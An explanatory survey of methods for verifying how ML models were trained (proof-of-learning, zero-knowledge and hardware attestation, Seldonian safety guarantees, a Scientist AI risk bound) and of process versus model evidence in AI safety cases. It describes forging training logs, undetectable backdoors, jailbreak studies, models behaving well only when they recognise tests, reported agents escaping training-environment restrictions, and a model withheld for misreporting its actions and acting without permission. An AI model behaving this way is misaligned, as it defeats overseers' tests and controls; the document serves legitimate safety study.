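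An outsider can't detect either mismatch from the weights, and the developer may not be honest. Brave, a browser company that works on verifiable training, points out that institutions can fail to meet their privacy claims because of hidden bugs, or on purpose to get a better model. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) proves that, if secure digital signatures exist, anyone can turn a private algorithm into one that behaves the same in every feasible test after training but reveals the training data to anyone who knows a secret trigger, so an audit that only queries the result couldn't find the trigger.

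The outsider therefore needs evidence about the run. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia and colleagues, 2021) proposed the kind of training log that Thudi and colleagues later used for their forged deletions. The developer saves the weights only at regular intervals (checkpoints), along with the settings and signatures of the examples used in between. The verifier replays the training from one checkpoint to the next and checks that the resulting weights match the saved ones within a tolerance. This tolerance has to allow for rounding differences between machines but stay far below the distance between two independent runs.

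The developer has to show the verifier the data and the intermediate weights, which many companies would refuse to do. Replaying the whole log takes as much compute as training. If the log is divided into 100 stretches, replaying five takes 5% of that compute, but a verifier who picks them at random will miss a single faked stretch 95% of the time. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes the same trade-off for rules that select which updates to check.

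Checking only the largest updates, as Jia and colleagues do, also lets a forger who knows the rule do those steps honestly and fake the small ones. Someone who has stolen a model could also exploit the tolerance by drawing a straight line from random weights to the stolen ones and logging points along it as checkpoints, spaced more closely than the tolerance. If they log a tiny learning rate too, the verifier's recomputed weights barely move from each fake checkpoint, so they land close enough to the next one to pass.

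Even an accurate training log is hard to use as evidence of differential privacy. To replay DP-SGD, the verifier needs the noise, which has to stay secret. The verifier would also have to make sure that the developer didn't try many random seeds and keep a convenient one.

### Checking which data the developer used

A log can also help show what data a model was trained on. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a public trust that lets developers train on its data and wants to know that they used nothing else. A developer could hide other data by training on privately scraped text before starting the log. The trust can guard against this by requiring the log to start from random weights and checking that each checkpoint results from training the previous one on the trust's data.

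*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) uses two further checks. In the first, the developer commits to the random seed before training, typically by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of it. Changing the seed later would change the fingerprint, so the developer cannot search for a seed that makes a false log fit.

The second check uses the fact that a model temporarily fits the examples it has just seen unusually well. If the log lists a document as used shortly before a checkpoint, the model's error on it at that checkpoint should be lower than on comparable documents from other parts of training. A document without this dip probably was not used. In experiments, these procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

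The second check works only on documents that the verifier has. It can expose a listed document that the developer left out of training, but a verifier looking for a secret extra dataset would have no documents to test and would have to replay the training. Neither check is private, since both let the verifier see data and checkpoints.

### Proving the run without showing it

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. Shamsabadi, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential-DPproof*, apply this to differentially private training. In outline, such a protocol works as follows:

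1. The developer publishes a fingerprint of the dataset, which prevents a later swap.
2. The developer and the auditor each contribute random bits and combine them. The result is random if either of them is honest, and only the developer learns it.
3. At every step, the developer proves that these bits selected the examples and generated the noise, and that the program computed and clipped the gradients as specified.
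4. The auditor checks the proofs and certifies ε and δ for the run.

An ordinary audit gives a lower bound on ε, while this certificate gives an upper bound because it shows that the run followed an algorithm with a proven ε. The auditor has to trust the cryptography and the privacy theorem, but not the developer, who doesn't have to reveal the data or the weights. Because the auditor takes part during training, this protocol cannot certify a model that is already trained.

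Shamsabadi and colleagues trained a classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs to 91% accuracy with a certified ε of 0.55 and δ of 10⁻⁵. This took about 100 hours, whereas ordinary training takes minutes to hours. Accuracy this high at such a small ε probably depends on features learned from public images, and the certificate would not cover the people in those images.

A fingerprint also fixes a dataset without showing that the developer assembled it honestly. The developer could enter Alice's record fifty times, and the certified ε would apply to each copy separately. The proof also doesn't cover trial runs that the developer made on the same data before calling the auditor, so the privacy loss from choosing settings can still go uncounted.

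*VeriDP* extends the method by proving each step separately and folding the proofs together as training goes on. The final certificate stays the same size however long training takes, and a verifier can catch a false update in the middle of the run.

The largest obstacle is scale. In *zkDL*, Sun, Bai and colleagues (2023) presented a proof of ordinary training and knew of no earlier one that could handle networks with a million weights. VaultGemma has about a billion weights. *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) extends the method to large language models, but nobody seems to have published a zero-knowledge proof of differentially private training for a model of VaultGemma's size.

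### Hardware that attests to its code

Secure hardware is much faster. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes processor features that decrypt data only inside the chip, such as Intel's SGX and AMD's SEV. Many of these chips also support remote attestation, in which the chip computes a fingerprint of a program as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. An outsider can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published training code. If the program also puts a fingerprint of the final weights into the signed message, the outsider can link the released model to that code.

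The outsider now has to trust the manufacturer and the chip's defences, whereas a zero-knowledge proof requires trust only in mathematics. Near and Darais warn that attackers have extracted sensitive data from several of these designs. An attacker who extracted the signing key could use it to attest to a training run that never happened.

Attestation also identifies the program without showing that it is correct. A chip would attest to code that shuffles its examples or draws noise with missing values, so someone would still have to check the code against the theorem.

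### What NIST tells evaluators to ask

Most buyers of privacy software will not see any such proof. NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. In March 2025 it published final guidelines for judging such promises, by Near, Darais and colleagues (2025). The draft of December 2023 covers the strength of the guarantee (ε and the unit of privacy), but also asks evaluators to look at the system around it:

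- Whom does the guarantee require people to trust, and do they deserve it? The draft calls this the most important consideration.
- Does the software use a well-tested library? The draft advises against custom code because of problems like Mironov's.
- Can an analyst learn something from how the system behaves? A query might run slowly only if Joe is in the data, or divide by zero only if he is.
- Who can read the raw data, and how well does the organisation protect it? A breach makes the guarantee meaningless.
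- Did the organisation need to collect the data at all?

DP-SGD normally falls under the central model of differential privacy, in which one trusted organisation holds everyone's raw data. A proof of training does not remove the need for this trust, because a developer can run the certified procedure and still copy the dataset elsewhere or publish it.

The alternative is the local model, in which people add noise to their own answers before sending them, as in the coin-flip survey. They don't have to trust the organisation, but the results are much less accurate, and according to the draft, developers typically don't use the local model for machine learning.

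Near and Darais want the guidelines to lead to a standard for certifying whole systems. They suggest it should include audits of the implementation and experiments that measure the privacy it provides, so that people who cannot follow the proof could rely on the certificate.

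## Bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous model

Proof that a developer ran a particular training algorithm helps with safety only if someone has also shown something about the models the algorithm tends to produce. A few researchers have tried to do this by bounding the probability that a training run produces an unacceptable model, using guarantees of the same general form as differential privacy.

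### Algorithms that can decline to return a model

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed what they call Seldonian algorithms, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The journal *Science* published a later version in 2019 as *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The user supplies a function g that measures some undesirable behaviour, scaled so that any value of 0 or below is acceptable, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. The training algorithm a must then satisfy

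Pr[g(a(D)) ≤ 0] ≥ 1 − δ.

Here the dataset D is a random draw from a source the user doesn't need to know anything about. Thomas and colleagues stress that the constraint determines which algorithms are acceptable, not which models are. The designer therefore has to satisfy the constraint before anyone applies the algorithm to data.

Most Seldonian algorithms work in four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
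2. Train a candidate model on the first part.
3. Measure the candidate's behaviour on the second part, and calculate an upper limit on g that is valid with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the candidate if the limit is 0 or below. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

Suppose a chatbot may give harmful replies to at most 1% of ordinary questions, and δ is 5%. If the candidate answers 300 test questions without a harmful reply, the 3/n rule from privacy audits gives an upper limit of 1% on its true rate, so it just passes. With one harmful reply in 300, the limit is about 1.6% and the algorithm returns nothing. With one in 500, the limit is about 0.95% and the candidate passes.

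The algorithm can return an unsafe model only if the candidate's true g is above 0 while the calculated limit is 0 or below. The limit is then lower than the true value, which happens with probability at most δ. This proof holds only if the algorithm chose the candidate without using the second part of the data. Otherwise it could favour candidates that happen to look good on those questions, much as auditors overstated ε by picking the best threshold afterwards.

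The guarantee covers the whole procedure, including runs that return nothing, and is easy to mistake for a claim about the models that pass. For example, if a training recipe always produces a chatbot with a harmful-reply rate slightly above 1%, about 50 candidates will pass the test by luck in 1,000 repetitions with fresh data. The guarantee holds because 95% of the repetitions return no unsafe model, but every model returned is unsafe.

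Repeated attempts weaken the guarantee too. If the developer responds to each "No Solution Found" by training another such candidate and testing it on fresh questions, the chance that an unsafe one passes within ten attempts is about 40%. The developer has to treat all the attempts as part of the algorithm, just as choosing the best of ten private runs counts towards ε.

#### Exam scores and insulin doses

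Thomas and colleagues tested the method on records of 43,303 students, predicting their grades in the first three semesters of university from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. The user of the Seldonian version asked that the average errors for men and women differ by no more than 0.05, and the algorithm achieved this with a probability of approximately 95%.

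In a second experiment, the algorithm adjusted the insulin doses of simulated patients with type 1 diabetes. The constraint prohibited new dosing rules that made dangerously low blood sugar more common than under the patient's existing rule. A standard algorithm often broke this constraint, even though its objective already penalised low blood sugar. The Seldonian algorithm could find improvements after three to six months of data, and it never broke the constraint in 200 trials, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 1.5%.

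Returning nothing is safe in the insulin experiment because the patient keeps the existing treatment. In other settings somebody has to check that the fallback is acceptable.

### The same test for language models

Developers usually turn a language model into a chatbot with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a Seldonian test to an existing method, Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF collects separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness, and trains a second model, the cost model, to score how harmful an answer is.

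Their algorithm first trains the chatbot to be as helpful as possible while keeping a pessimistic estimate of its average cost below a threshold. The estimate is pessimistic because a chatbot tuned on one set of prompts will look safer on those prompts than it is in general. The algorithm then scores the chatbot's answers to held-out prompts, calculates an upper limit on the average cost, and returns the chatbot only if the limit is low enough.

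Chittepu and colleagues tested three small models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. They asked GPT-4 to compare one model's answers to 100 new prompts with those of a Safe RLHF model. GPT-4 judged the new method's answers more helpful in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 and more harmful in 29.

They checked the guarantee by running the algorithm 30 times with δ = 0.1, on datasets of 1,000 prompts resampled from a larger one. No run returned an unsafe model. If the runs were independent, that would put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, barely enough to support the claimed 10%. However, all 30 candidates passed the safety test, apparently because the pessimistic training had already made them safe, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a model.

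In another experiment they tried five cost thresholds, from lenient to strict. The new method met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each setting only once and say that a single trial is not enough to establish a failure rate.

#### What the constraint leaves out

The limit applies to the cost model's average score, which is an imperfect measure of actual harm. A chatbot that scored −1 on 99% of prompts and +50 on the other 1% would average about −0.5 and could meet a threshold of zero. The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary, because Chittepu and colleagues train the cost model only on which of two answers is more harmful, and adding the same number to every score would not change those comparisons. Safe RLHF's training objective has extra terms that push the scores of harmful and harmless answers apart, but the new method drops them.

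Their upper limit comes from Student's t-test, which assumes that the average of the test scores follows a bell curve. This is a good approximation for large samples of ordinary scores but a poor one for rare harms. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful replies to 2% of questions, the allowed limit is 1%, and the test uses 50 questions with a yes-or-no score. There is a 36% chance that none of the replies is harmful, in which case the scores don't vary, the t-test adds no margin, and the chatbot passes. The guarantee's true failure probability is therefore at least 36%, although the stated δ might be 5%. Chittepu and colleagues used up to 4,000 test prompts and graded scores, which makes this problem less serious, and they note that Hoeffding's inequality avoids the assumption when scores have known bounds. But for the 1% limit, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 15,000 questions without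 a harmful reply, while the exact calculation needs 300.

The proof also assumes that users' prompts keep coming from the same source as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may rephrase harmful requests to get past the model. An attacker who searches for a prompt that works is not sampling from that source.

### Rarity and enrichment

Some dangerous behaviour may not show up in any test before deployment. For example, a model might behave well whenever it can tell that someone is evaluating it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to bound the probability that training produces such a model, without relying on tests of the model. Their argument covers a proposed system, Scientist AI, but not today's chatbots.

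The core of Scientist AI is a predictor that takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. Training pushes it towards the answers that Bayes' rule would give from a fixed dataset and a fixed set of starting beliefs. The dataset records most text as a claim someone made, such as "this author wrote X", rather than recording X as a fact. This is meant to let the predictor explain what people say without learning to imitate them. A guardrail written in ordinary code withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the chance of a specified harm by too much.

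A predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than a chosen amount compared with a system that never answers. For example, if the harm has a background chance of 1 in 10,000 and the chosen amount is 0.1, a dangerous predictor raises the chance above about 1.1 in 10,000. The guardrail depends on the predictor's own estimates, so a dangerous predictor must underestimate the harm on the questions that matter.

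#### The bound

A bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model should start from the fraction of accurate networks that are dangerous, not the tiny fraction of all randomly initialized networks that are. Suppose one random network in a million predicts fairly accurately, one in a thousand of the accurate ones is dangerous, and the inaccurate ones are harmless. Then only one random network in a billion is dangerous, but training moves almost every run into the accurate group, where the fraction is one in a thousand.

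Bengio and colleagues therefore sort predictors into bands by their loss, the number that training minimises. The argument then uses two quantities:

- R, the rarity, is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any band under the random starting distribution.
- C, the enrichment, is the largest factor by which training can raise that fraction within a band.

At any step of training, the probability of having a dangerous predictor is the sum, over all bands, of the probability of being in the band times the fraction of dangerous predictors there. Each of those fractions is at most C × R, and the probabilities of the bands add up to 1, so

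Pr[the predictor is dangerous] ≤ C × R.

For example, if R were 10⁻⁹ and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most 10⁻⁶. Nobody has measured either quantity, and Bengio and colleagues say neither can be computed directly in practice.

Like differential privacy, the inequality within each band limits how much more likely a certain set of models can be under training than under some reference distribution. A factor of 1,000 corresponds to an ε of about 6.9. The inequality also resembles the earlier bound on poisoned examples, which was useful only to someone who knew how often clean training produces the flaw. But unlike C, which is an assumption about one set of models, the factor for DP-SGD is proven for every set.

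#### Keeping consequences out of training

The main reason to expect a modest C is the requirement that no part of training reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what happens, or is expected to happen, when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning from outcomes in the world, as well as subtler feedback such as keeping whichever saved version made the smallest errors after deployment. Without such feedback, training could favour dangerous predictors only by accident.

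The predictor may still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers. The developer may later record those consequences and add them to the dataset for a new training run, but not for the current one. Bengio and colleagues describe RLHF as rewarding outputs for their effects on evaluators, so their bound would not cover a chatbot trained by Chittepu and colleagues' method.

Bengio and colleagues also give a stricter, mathematical version of the requirement. Relabelling future events in a way that leaves the past and the starting beliefs unchanged must not change how training treats predictors. In one example, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A predictor that satisfies this symmetry cannot steer the number towards +10 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −10. It could still steer the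 number towards 0, which is its own mirror image. They call the requirement strong and hard to check from a system's behaviour, and they leave its exact relation to the informal rule for later work.

#### Whether dangerous predictors are rare

The case for a small R is that serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. Bengio and colleagues imagine a predictor used as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 crucial messages for each. To allow all of this harm, the predictor would have to misjudge all 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors in a band made any given misjudgment, and the misjudgments were independent, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

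They present this as a rough sense of scale. The theorem does not assume independence, but this estimate depends heavily on it. If a predictor underestimates the risk of flattery in general, that one flaw could produce all 10,000 misjudgments, and the fraction would be nearer 1% than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They concede in an appendix that the rarity can collapse when harmful errors line up with directions in which the weights can vary widely with little effect on the loss. The argument depends on whether harmful errors do line up this way, which is an empirical question about neural networks.

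A claim that R is small would be hard to settle. Bengio and colleagues suggest that testers train many predictors and search for dangerous ones within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not confirm it, a limitation that privacy audits share. Confirming a rarity of 10⁻⁹ by plain sampling would take about three billion predictors from the band. Drawing random weights would not supply them, because a random network essentially never predicts as well as a trained one. The paper mentions sampling methods from statistical physics as possible probes.

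#### Objections and limits

One objection is that any sufficiently capable system with a lasting goal, even accurate prediction, might come to seek influence or resist being switched off. Bengio and colleagues reply that the dataset is fixed during training, so a predictor gains nothing by changing the world to make it more predictable. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions.

A related worry is that training could produce a system inside the network that pursues goals nobody rewarded. They reply that such a system would still need the same coordinated pattern of errors to cause harm, so the bound covers it. That is correct, but the bound is reassuring only if C and R are small, and someone who fears hidden goals will expect one or both to be large.

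Critics may also doubt that a predictor's answers reflect what it has worked out internally. Scientist AI has to write out the intermediate statements behind its predictions, and training checks them for consistency. Bengio and colleagues accept that this only partly solves the problem, because some internal knowledge may be impossible to put into words.

They list further limits. The argument concerns only harm from the predictor's own misalignment, and leaves out honest mistakes, human misuse, attacks through crafted questions, and agents that other developers build on top of it. It measures safety against the best conclusion from the available data, which may miss a hazard. Answers that each pass the guardrail might still cause harm together, and the argument needs a separate assumption that this doesn't happen when the predictor is ideal. It also covers one predictor at a time. The procedure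 for labelling claims and facts exists only as a set of requirements, so there is no complete system to test yet.

The paper also has a simpler result that does not require the assumption about C. With enough computation, the predictor approaches the ideal one, so if the guardrail is adequate for the ideal predictor, the system is safe in the limit. This result does not cover a predictor trained for a finite time.

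### What each guarantee averages over

The guarantees differ in what they apply to and in the source of their probabilities. The comparison should also include conformal prediction, which attaches ranges to a model's predictions.

| Guarantee | Holds for | The probability averages over | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set of models | The algorithm's random choices | A proof, and a program that implements it correctly |
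| Conformal prediction, average version | Every model and every source of data | The calibration data and the new case | The new case coming from the same source |
| Seldonian algorithm | Every source of data, for a harm that the user defines | The draw of the dataset and the algorithm's random choices | Deployment resembling the test data, and a valid confidence limit |
| Bengio and colleagues' bound | Every step of training, for one defined harm and a fixed dataset | The random starting weights and the randomness of training | Two unmeasured quantities, C and R |

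Only differential privacy's guarantee holds for every possible dataset. A Seldonian algorithm can return an unsafe model every time it runs on an unlucky set of test questions, and its guarantee only ensures that such sets are rare. Someone who tampers with the test data can create one deliberately.

Unlike a differential privacy guarantee, a Seldonian guarantee may not hold after fine-tuning. It covers only one set of models, those with an acceptable g, and fine-tuning can move a model out of that set.

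*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) compares Seldonian guarantees with limits on an average, such as the average rate of harm. Limits on the average are tighter but permit occasional violations, and neither type is better in every case. The paper adds that a Seldonian algorithm cannot regulate a model that someone else has already trained. The algorithm's final test can still be useful on such a model, because anyone with fresh questions can put a confidence limit on its rate of harmful replies.

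### How much runs of one recipe differ

The earlier example of a recipe that produces a flawed model 1% of the time did not show how much training runs vary in practice. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed that two runs that differ only in the random seed can reach nearly the same overall accuracy and still disagree on individual predictions and on measured biases.

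Safety behaviour also varies with the random seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on harmless question-and-answer data, repeating each run with five seeds. They counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning made the models less safe in every case. In the most extreme case, models trained with the same data and settings fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Some of this gap comes from chance in how a model words its replies, since repeated tests of a single model also gave different scores.

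Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied the pretraining run as well. For each of 25 pretraining datasets, they used three models that differed only in the pretraining seed. They then gave two copies of each of these 75 models the same safety training, with the examples in a different order for each copy, which produced 150 models of about a billion weights each. Every model answered 3,212 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past its refusals) 20 times each, and a separate model graded the answers.

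Chang and colleagues compared two models by correlating how often they failed to refuse each prompt. A correlation of 1 means that the same prompts work on both.

| What two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run, with safety training in a different order | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with a different seed | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work on a model therefore depends much more on its particular pretraining run than on its data. This matters to testers because the most effective of 91 attack templates on a model was still the most effective after a change of pretraining seed in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the safety training changed. However, the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on another model trained on the same data.

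The overall failure rate follows a different pattern. The pretraining data explained about 49% of its variation, the pretraining run 32% and the order of safety training 19%. These estimates are uncertain, and the share for pretraining data could be anywhere from 12% to 70%. They suggest that roughly half of the variation comes from chance differences between runs of the same training recipe, so a developer who tests one model and then retrains it from scratch would need to test the new one.

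Fixing the seed doesn't remove this chance. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on their own hardware. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds are. The researchers attribute this to small differences in the order in which graphics chips carry out calculations, and to differences in hardware and software.

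These experiments measure common failures in small models. They cannot estimate the small probability in Bengio and colleagues' bound, since even 150 independent runs without a dangerous model would be compatible with a rate of 2%.

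## Evidence about the process and evidence about the model in AI safety arguments

Nobody can yet prove that training a highly capable language model has only a small chance of producing a dangerous one, so developers argue for safety from less formal evidence. Model evidence comes from examining the model itself, for example by counting its harmful replies. Process evidence concerns how people made and managed the model, including what data they used, what the training rewarded, and who could stop it.

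### What tests of a finished model can miss

It takes about 30,000 independent trials without a failure to show, at 95% confidence, that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tries, according to the 3/n rule used in privacy audits. If one trial fails, the required number rises to about 47,000.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that someone who starts with no particular view of a system's failure rate and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only about even odds of running that long again without a failure. A chatbot that passes 30,000 test conversations therefore has roughly a 50% chance of failing in the next 30,000. If people hold 100 million conversations with it every day, it will reach that number in about 26 seconds.

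Littlewood and Strigini had systems such as aircraft controls in mind. The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years, so testing alone cannot show that an aircraft meets it. AI developers can test faster because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. But someone has to notice each failure. If graders miss half of them, 30,000 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000. The trials must also resemble real use, which they don't if attackers search for prompts that cause failures.

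The evidence is much weaker if the model can recognise tests. Suppose a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those. Only 300 of the 30,000 trials then show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, and 300 clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. The testers don't know which trials these are or how few there are.

#### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A trainer can also sabotage a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm adds a secret check for a valid digital signature, which can be hidden in tiny changes to an application's figures. When the check succeeds, the model gives whatever answer the firm wants. Without the firm's secret key, finding an application on which the altered and original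 models disagree is as hard as forging a signature. If the signature scheme is secure, no efficient test of the model's answers can find the backdoor.

An inspector who can read the weights might still notice the extra check. Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, for a simpler learning method, hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. In it, the firm runs the prescribed training program on the bank's data and tampers only with the random numbers. This proof also depends on a cryptographic assumption.

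Process evidence could rule out this tampering if it covered the random numbers. Replaying the training log would not be enough, because the firm did follow the program. The protocol of Shamsabadi and colleagues would address this by having the auditor contribute some of the random bits. These results concern deliberate sabotage and do not suggest that ordinary training creates such backdoors.

#### Harm before there is a finished model

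Tests before release also come too late to prevent harm during training. After OpenAI's agents repeatedly got past the restrictions on their training and test environments in 2026, the company paused training for two weeks in one case, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), and for 11 days in another, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026). A safety argument that covers training has to rely on tests of unfinished models, the training method, and the barriers around both.

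### Why a good process can still produce a bad model

A theorem links DP-SGD's training steps to its privacy guarantee, but no theorem connects reviewing datasets, or training on human preferences, to how safely a model behaves. Bengio and colleagues' bound has the right form but depends on two unmeasured quantities.

The model is also what acts, and training runs that use the same recipe can produce different models, as Chang and colleagues' jailbreak tests showed. A developer can improve its process and still get a worse model. In September 2026 OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, because of the results of internal tests. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), quotes the company's explanation that the new model was less honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. A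 record of careful training would not have outweighed these test results.

Process evidence can still change what a test result means. Suppose that a careless process gives one model in ten a hidden flaw, a careful process gives one in a thousand the same flaw, and the test misses half of the flawed models. A model that passes has a 5.3% chance of being flawed if it came from the careless process and a 0.05% chance if it came from the careful one. What we can conclude from a pass depends on the process, much as what a reader could learn about Bob from the printed 41.2% depended on which program printed it.

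The two rates are hard to estimate. A factory that makes thousands of parts can measure how often its process produces defective ones. AI companies release only a few major models a year and change their methods between them, so their record is weak evidence about the next model. Littlewood and Strigini had the same doubt about software. They thought experience with earlier products of the same process was too limited to support claims of very low failure rates.

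### The dispute over aircraft software

For decades, aviation regulators have relied on process evidence for software. The current standard, DO-178C (2011), sorts software into levels by how much harm its failure could cause. For the strictest level, where a failure could bring down the aircraft, it lists 71 objectives covering planning, written requirements, code reviews, testing and change control.

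One objective in DO-178C concerns how thoroughly the tests exercise the code. Suppose a program opens a valve if A is true and either B or C is true. The tests have to show that each condition can change the decision by itself, which takes four of the eight possible combinations of A, B and C. This is evidence about how well the developer tested. DO-178C does not convert it into a failure rate, and completing all 71 objectives does not justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours.

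In *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), John McDermid argued that there was little evidence that the activities in software safety standards make software safer. He wanted developers to identify the hazards of a particular product and show how it avoids them. *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by the US National Research Council, asked developers to state what their software must do to be dependable and to give evidence that it does. It also called for a rigorous process, partly because without one nobody can be sure that the evidence applies to the installed program.

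Defenders can reply that DO-178C already requires evidence about the product, such as test results, and that airliner software has a very good record. But compliance mainly shows that the software meets its requirements, which may themselves be wrong. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software relied on a single sensor, as its designers had specified, and pushed the nose down when that sensor was faulty.

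The aviation record is hard to transfer to AI. Engineers can trace each part of an aircraft program back to a written requirement. Nobody can do this for the weights of a neural network, because nobody wrote them. An AI developer who adopted all of aviation's paperwork would still lack the link between requirements and code that makes the paperwork informative.

### Safety cases before and after deployment

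McDermid's proposal resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and developers and the UK's AI Security Institute have since adopted them for AI. Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, want developers to be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

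Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have taken the term "safety case" from safety engineering but left out much of the method. In most AI work, they write, the argument starts when a model is ready for release, and the developer calls the model safe because nobody could find a problem with it. A safety engineer would start the argument at the design stage and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

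They compare AI models with aircraft engines. Engineers do test engines before use, for instance by firing birds into them. But they call an engine safe mainly because of design decisions that reduce the chance of harm, and the tests are one step in the argument. For AI, they suggest that a developer should record decisions such as:

- changing the pretraining data to limit what a model learns about weapons;
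- considering, before building a new kind of model, whether its written reasoning will become harder to follow.

Feakins and colleagues also oppose splitting the argument into parts, such as a safety case for pretraining alone, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They reject the suggestion that arguments about an organisation's culture matter only for weaker models, because a more capable model needs a more careful organisation.

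Their objection applies better to existing templates than to Buhl and colleagues' definition, which already includes training and fine-tuning. The comparison with engines also assumes that developers can predict the effects of their decisions. Engineers know how metal fatigues, so they can predict how a blade's thickness affects when it will crack, but AI developers usually cannot predict the effect of a decision about training data in this way. O'Brien and colleagues' filter is a partial exception, because a document that it removes cannot influence the weights.

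A longer argument can also be worse if nobody challenges it. Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving what the developer already planned to do. They think collecting evidence about risks throughout development guards against this, though a company can just as easily file useless documents at every stage.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

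OpenAI's rules used to focus on release. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) required sufficient safeguards before deployment for models that reached "High" capability in a dangerous field, such as cyberattacks. Only models that reached "Critical" capability, the next level up, also needed them during development.

OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (RL) continues. In RL, a program scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Ideally the documents would amount to full safety cases, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". The company concedes that it will be hard to make these as rigorous as safety cases in aviation or nuclear power.

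The proposal mixes several kinds of evidence. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes checks on the process, such as reviewing the training tasks by hand and with AI agents so that models don't earn high scores by cheating. Developers would also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and could not continue the run if the rate passed a set limit. Other measures are precautions in case the model is dangerous anyway. OpenAI wants to use partly trained models to attack its own sandboxes (the closed environments where models run), and to store records of the models' activity where nobody can alter them.

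A Chinese news report by Bu Shuqing, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, gives the most detail on who decides:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another member of the team writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving an independent estimate of the risk.
3. The training team responds.
4. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
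5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, a prepared plan for pausing the affected runs takes effect.

Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alarm in time, and auditors would get enough access to check the claims. The dissent and the vetoes guard against safety that exists only on paper, although everyone in the procedure works for the company. Mowshowitz would also give the board and technical staff a veto. He wants OpenAI to treat a model's attempt to do something forbidden as an incident even if a barrier stops it. He thinks the full list would be a great improvement but still not a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

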